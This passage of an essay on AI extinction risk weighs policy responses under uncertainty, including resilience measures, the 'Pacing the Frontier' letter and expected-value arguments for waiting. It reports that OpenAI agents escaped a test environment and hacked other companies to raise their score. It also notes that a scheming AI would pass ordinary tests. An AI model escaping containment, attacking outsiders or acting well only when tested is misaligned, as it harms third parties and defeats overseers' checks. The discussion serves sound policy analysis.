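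Some scenarios may be impossible to list. Nielsen (2024) points out in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that discovering any route to disaster people can describe today doesn't take superhuman intelligence. People have overlooked dangers that took much less intelligence to discover. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew explosives well, was sure that the atomic bomb would never go off. Knight set aside a category for events "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that failing to foresee them hardly counts as an error of judgment.

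Nielsen quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that it would be unreasonable to ask for a complete recipe for surviving technology. He put his hope in "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". This is good advice if people have time to notice and correct a mistake before the next decision. But von Neumann blamed the danger on the speed of progress, and AI could leave much less time between decisions than nuclear weapons did.

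### Policies for people who can't agree on a number

Yudkowsky and Soares think even a fifty-fifty chance of extinction would justify a strong international response. With the payoffs in the worked decision, waiting is better even at 5%, so an argument for caution can rest on odds far below even, though it also needs a response that works. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that humanity is able to hit the brakes on AI development, but that the response will probably be badly targeted unless people understand the problem and don't just fear it.

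Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw a very different conclusion from the same lack of reliable numbers. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that a well-grounded probability needs either a record of similar events, as car insurers have, or a precise model, as poker players have. They think AI risk has neither, so governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of its probability. They also object to restricting people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

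They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They list three groups of policies that they think would help whatever happens with AI:

- protecting democratic institutions, such as a free press
- building technical expertise in government and funding research on AI's risks
- setting up early warning systems, reporting requirements for AI failures, and legal protection for whistleblowers

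Some of these would also reduce the uncertainty. For example, researchers know little about how criminals use AI, partly because the main database of incidents relies on news reports.

Narayanan and Kapoor also support open AI models and more competition among developers, which they admit could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend these policies cautiously and want governments to be ready to change course. But the policies depend on AI remaining controllable, and they fail Narayanan and Kapoor's own test that a policy should do no harm if its assumptions are wrong. They would reply that the alternative is dangerous too, because if only a few companies are allowed to build powerful AI, many products will share the same weaknesses, and a single leak could defeat the whole policy.

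*AI is not normal technology* argues that AI could turn out not to be an ordinary technology even if its effects arrive gradually at first. It still accepts that many of Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right, because defenses have to keep up with attackers who also use AI. That is some evidence that the policies are robust, since people with opposite views of AI can support them. But while resilience can help a country recover from a wave of cyberattacks and protect itself better next time, it doesn't help if the first disaster kills everyone.

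A third group wants to be able to slow AI development without committing to do so yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives were among the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier", a letter published on July 28. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, argues that nobody knows what the future will bring, and that if people do need to slow down, it will by then be too late to start building the tools.

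An accident had made the idea of slowing down more popular. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked at least two other companies while trying to get a better score. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then said that developers might have to slow down to allow "enough time for society to harden". The headline's prisoner's dilemma is that each company might gladly slow down if the others did, but would fall behind if it slowed down alone, so the signatories wanted governments involved.

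Governments could slow AI development without stopping it. For example, a law could require outside testing and make developers wait a few months before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Even a short wait has drawbacks. If p is only 1% in the worked decision, waiting gives up about 32 points of expected value. In reality, some people would die of diseases that AI could have helped cure, and, as Cowen warns, a rival might not wait. Sarma and colleagues add that badly designed rules can favor large companies over new ones, and that nobody can count the inventions people never pursued because of such rules.

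Waiting is also worthwhile only if people use the time well. If waiting halves the probability of catastrophe instead of cutting it to a quarter, going ahead is better for any p below 7%. If waiting doesn't reduce the probability at all, going ahead is always better. A few months might be long enough to test a model thoroughly, but probably not to solve a difficult research problem.

The time could also produce evidence that settles the decision. Suppose researchers found evidence that was five times as likely to appear if going ahead would end in catastrophe as it was if going ahead would be safe. The whole range from 1% to 40% would then move above 4.8%, and all three rules would favor waiting. To move the whole range below 4.8%, researchers would need evidence that was more than 13 times as likely to appear if going ahead would be safe. Good behavior in ordinary tests is unlikely to be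 that strong, because a scheming AI would behave well in them too.
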